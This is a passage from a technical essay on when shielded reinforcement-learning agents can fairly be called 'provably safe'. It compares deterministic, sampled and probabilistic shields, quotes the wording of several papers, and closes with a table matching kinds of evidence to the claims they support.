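The guarantee also depends on what counts as unsafe. For self-driving cars, engineers often settle for legal safety, which ignores unavoidable collisions caused by other drivers, so a car that is provably safe in this sense can still crash. Krasowski and colleagues also relax their own criterion by including some methods designed for disturbances of unlimited size, for which they note that hard guarantees are generally impossible. They include these methods because a bound on the disturbance would make them provably safe, but their comparison table does not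 mark which ones they are.

Könighofer and colleagues use the term more broadly. They write in the abstract of their overview that shielding "ensures provable safety for RL", and the overview covers both shields that rule out violations and shields that limit their probability. They also list as a key point that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". For example, a shield can prevent the agent from entering a state marked "collision", but it cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly.

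### What the proof is about

Take the two-cell example with the narrow strip [0.999, 1), and suppose that none of the engineer's 459 samples landed in it. The table then permits "run" everywhere in A. All of the following statements about this table are true:

- In the sampled game, no play that starts in A and follows the table reaches an unsafe cell.
- If the recorded successors include all the real ones, a system that starts in A is surely safe under the table.
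- The sampling procedure had at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a table with a missed measure of at most 0.01 for "run" in A, and this table has one.

Yet an agent that chooses "run" at x = 0.9995 reaches an unsafe state two steps later.

The first statement is a proof about the finite model. It holds for any list of successors, even an invented one, because the algorithm that solves the game never checks the list against the system. The second is a valid proof about the real system, but it relies on an assumption that is false here. The third is a statistical claim about the model. Tests of whole runs instead give a statistical claim about the system combined with the agent used in those tests.

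"Provably safe" is a fair description of a system if a proof like the second one applies to it, the author states the assumption, and there is independent reason to believe that assumption. The physics of a water tank may provide such a reason, but a list of successors seen so far does not.

One way to check whether "provably safe" is a fair description is to imagine an accident and ask which premise must have been false. If a proof derives safety from a Lipschitz constant and an accurate simulator, an accident would mean that the constant was too low, the simulator was wrong, or someone misapplied the proof. If the engineer claimed only that the missed measure is at most ε, an accident need not contradict that claim.

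### How authors word their claims

In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues distinguish proven safety from statistical safety. They write in the abstract that hard guarantees are out of reach and offer "strong statistical safety guarantees" instead. Their theorem covers only the complete successor relation, and they say so when they replace it with samples. In their results table, the shield from the reachability tool is "safe by construction", while the sampled shields have either a confidence interval or a note that a test found an unsafe run. Their conclusion is slightly too broad, because they claim with high statistical confidence that "the shields avoid unsafe outcomes in the case studies" without mentioning that the million-run tests used an agent that acts at random.

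In their abstract, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues promise "strict formal guarantees" and state in the same sentence that the safety-relevant dynamics must be known. They also write that the agent "stays safe at training and test time". They define safety as a probabilistic property, so the agent "stays safe" if its risk stays within the budget, even if some runs fail.

Other papers on probabilistic shields prove weaker guarantees than a reader may expect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) computes for each action the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield blocks an action if this probability is too high compared with that of the safest action. The paper's theorem states that the shield leaves the lowest achievable risk unchanged, because it never blocks the safest action.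 The theorem does not bound the risk of an agent that chooses other permitted actions.

Read closely, the abstract fits this theorem: the shield "enables" decisions to satisfy safety constraints "with high probability". In the introduction, Jansen and colleagues propose constraints that "enforce safety violations to occur only with small probability". "Enforce" is an overstatement, because they later acknowledge that "a sequence of bad choices" may cause a violation with high probability.

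Jansen and colleagues' experiments also show the difference. In a Pac-Man maze with three ghosts, the shielded agent won 7 per cent of its training games, and in a larger maze with four ghosts its win rate was 0.00. Every game it did not win ended with a ghost catching it. They explain that a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot keep the agent from being encircled. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), the conference version, says in its abstract that the shield "restricts the agent from taking unsafe actions", which is accurate if "unsafe" means "riskier than the threshold allows".

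Könighofer and colleagues explain the problem with a small example. An agent takes four steps. At each step, action A carries no risk and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk over the four steps should be at most 0.1. Their probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent can still keep its risk within the limit from then on. Taking B once and A ever after has a risk of exactly 0.1, so the shield permits B at the first step. At the second step the same calculation starts afresh, and the shield permits B again. An agent that takes B every time fails with probability

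1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

more than three times the limit. Könighofer and colleagues say openly that a shielded agent may fail to meet the specification in this way. "Ensures provable safety" in the abstract is therefore too strong for this kind of shield, even if its model is perfect.

Heck and colleagues write that shields which judge each action separately in this way "do not guarantee any safety". Their paper's title refers to guaranteeing probabilistic safety, and some of their shields do guarantee it for a known finite MDP. They add in the introduction that an agent's decisions are safe "within the assumed model".

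They also prove that a shield with a guarantee of this kind may have to block acceptable policies to be safe. Suppose a coin toss takes an agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent is in the first room, the shield has no record of what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow one that always fails. A classical shield, which permits no risk, can be safe and still allow every safe policy, and readers who know classical shields may expect both properties from any shield.

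*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes its shields precisely. According to its abstract, a shield limits the agent to actions "for which acting safely remains feasible", a claim about what the agent can do next. The abstract also states the assumption that the transition graph is known. The paper warns that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds, because the shield ignores risks taken earlier.

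The paper also shows why a statistically valid model is not enough to make a shield conservative. Suppose an action's risk is estimated at between 10 and 30 per cent, and the permitted risk is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and permits it. The description "computed from a model with a PAC guarantee" would be true of both shields, although only the robust one errs on the side of safety.

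The wording of Goodall and Belardinelli's titles is not evidence of an overstatement. Unlike *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) mentions guarantees in its title, but it also includes the words "approximate" and "probabilistic". *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Goodall and colleagues as estimating safety from trajectories simulated in a learned model. With such a method, a guarantee about the real system must include a bound on the model's error, and the conditions of that bound are too long for a title.

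### How a claim loses its conditions

A claim can become too strong because the solver's output looks the same whatever successors it is given. Brorholt and colleagues define a safety strategy as one under which every run is safe. Later they use the same term for what the solver returns on sampled successors, describing "a safety strategy that we find to be statistically safe", although by their definition a safety strategy would need no statistical test. A reader who sees only the figures, with their "most permissive safety strategies", could be misled, but the paper as a whole is not misleading because it also states that a sampled strategy may be unsafe.

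Authors may also shorten "probabilistic guarantee" to "guarantee". *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al.) states in its abstract that a shield attached to a learning agent "guarantees safety during learning and execution phases". The abstract does not qualify "guarantees", although one of the types of shield it lists is probabilistic.

A later paper can drop the conditions of an earlier result. Könighofer and colleagues cite the 2023 paper by Brorholt and colleagues as an approach "based on discretization" and do not mention the sampling. This omission is not a false claim, because they attribute no guarantee to that approach. But their article presents shields in general as mechanisms with formal guarantees, so a reader may assume that this one has them too. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits classic shields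 with "unconditional safety guarantees", presumably meaning that they permit no risk. The shields' correctness still depends on the model, as Alshiekh and colleagues recognized when they proved it only for environments that conform to the abstraction.

None of the passages quoted here claims that a sampled shield is safe with probability 1. The clear overstatements concern probabilistic shields. In the papers by Jansen and colleagues and by Könighofer and colleagues, the correction appears a few pages later, where someone who reads only the abstract will miss it.

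### The case for accepting a small risk

One argument for using "provably safe" more loosely is that every proof about a physical system rests on assumptions, such as a measured Lipschitz constant or maximum wind speed, that can be wrong. If an engineer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the constant used in a proof is too low, a system with a well-tested failure rate of one in a million may be the better choice. "Provably safe" describes the kind of argument made for a system's safety, so a provably safe system can be more dangerous than one that has only been tested.

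Allowing no risk can also greatly reduce performance. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package while the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long route around a building, while shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these looser shields, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield, but it had more violations than with the strict shield.

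In aviation, society accepts a small risk of catastrophic failure. A common target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. (Butler and Finelli used a stricter figure, 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission.) At exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, an aircraft that flies 100,000 hours has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 such aircraft flies a billion hours, and the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. Because the target is a rate for a stated length of operation, anyone can calculate the risk for a larger fleet or a longer period. "Safe with probability 1" would imply no failures in either case.

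The defence therefore holds for an engineer who states a rate and a horizon and has evidence for both. For a sampled shield, that evidence takes a very large number of simulations. At ten steps a second, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires an ε of about 2.8×10⁻¹⁴ by the bound Tε, and the bound's premise about the agent's behaviour must also hold. Finding a single successor with this probability, for one cell and one action, takes about 1.7×10¹⁴ simulations at 99 per cent confidence, or about 50 years at the speed of the bouncing-ball simulator. Even then, the remaining 1 per cent chance of a faulty table is ten million times the target. Lowering that chance to 10⁻⁹ takes 4.5 times as many simulations.

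All proofs have assumptions, but an assumption is different from an allowance for error. If the Lipschitz constant is right, no run is unsafe, whereas unsafe runs may still exist even if the bound on the missed measure is right, because the engineer has accepted a gap of size ε.

### Which sentence the evidence supports

All the sentences below except the first assume that the simulator or model is accurate and that the shield receives the correct current state. The rows about surely safe systems also assume that the system starts in the winning region.

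| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A solved game on sampled successors | "No play of this finite model that follows the table reaches an unsafe cell." |
| A solved game on successors that provably include all real ones, given stated assumptions | "If these assumptions hold, the system is surely safe with any agent under this shield." |
| Samples that find every successor with confidence 1−δ, given a known p_min or Lipschitz constant | "If this constant is right, we have confidence 1−δ that the system is surely safe with any agent." |
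| A bound on the missed measure of every cell-action pair | "With confidence 1−δ, a fresh sample from any pair is a miss with probability at most ε." |
| The same bound, and a limit κ on how far the agent's states depart from the sampling distribution | "With confidence 1−δ, this agent stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1−Tκε." |
| A shield that judges each action by the lowest risk still achievable | "After each action that meets the limit, the agent can still keep its risk over the next h steps within it." |
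| A shield with a risk budget p and known transition probabilities | "Any agent under this shield violates safety with probability at most p, however long it runs." |
| n independent test runs without a violation | "With confidence 1−α, this agent, from these starting states, violates safety within T steps with probability at most 1−α^(1/n)." |
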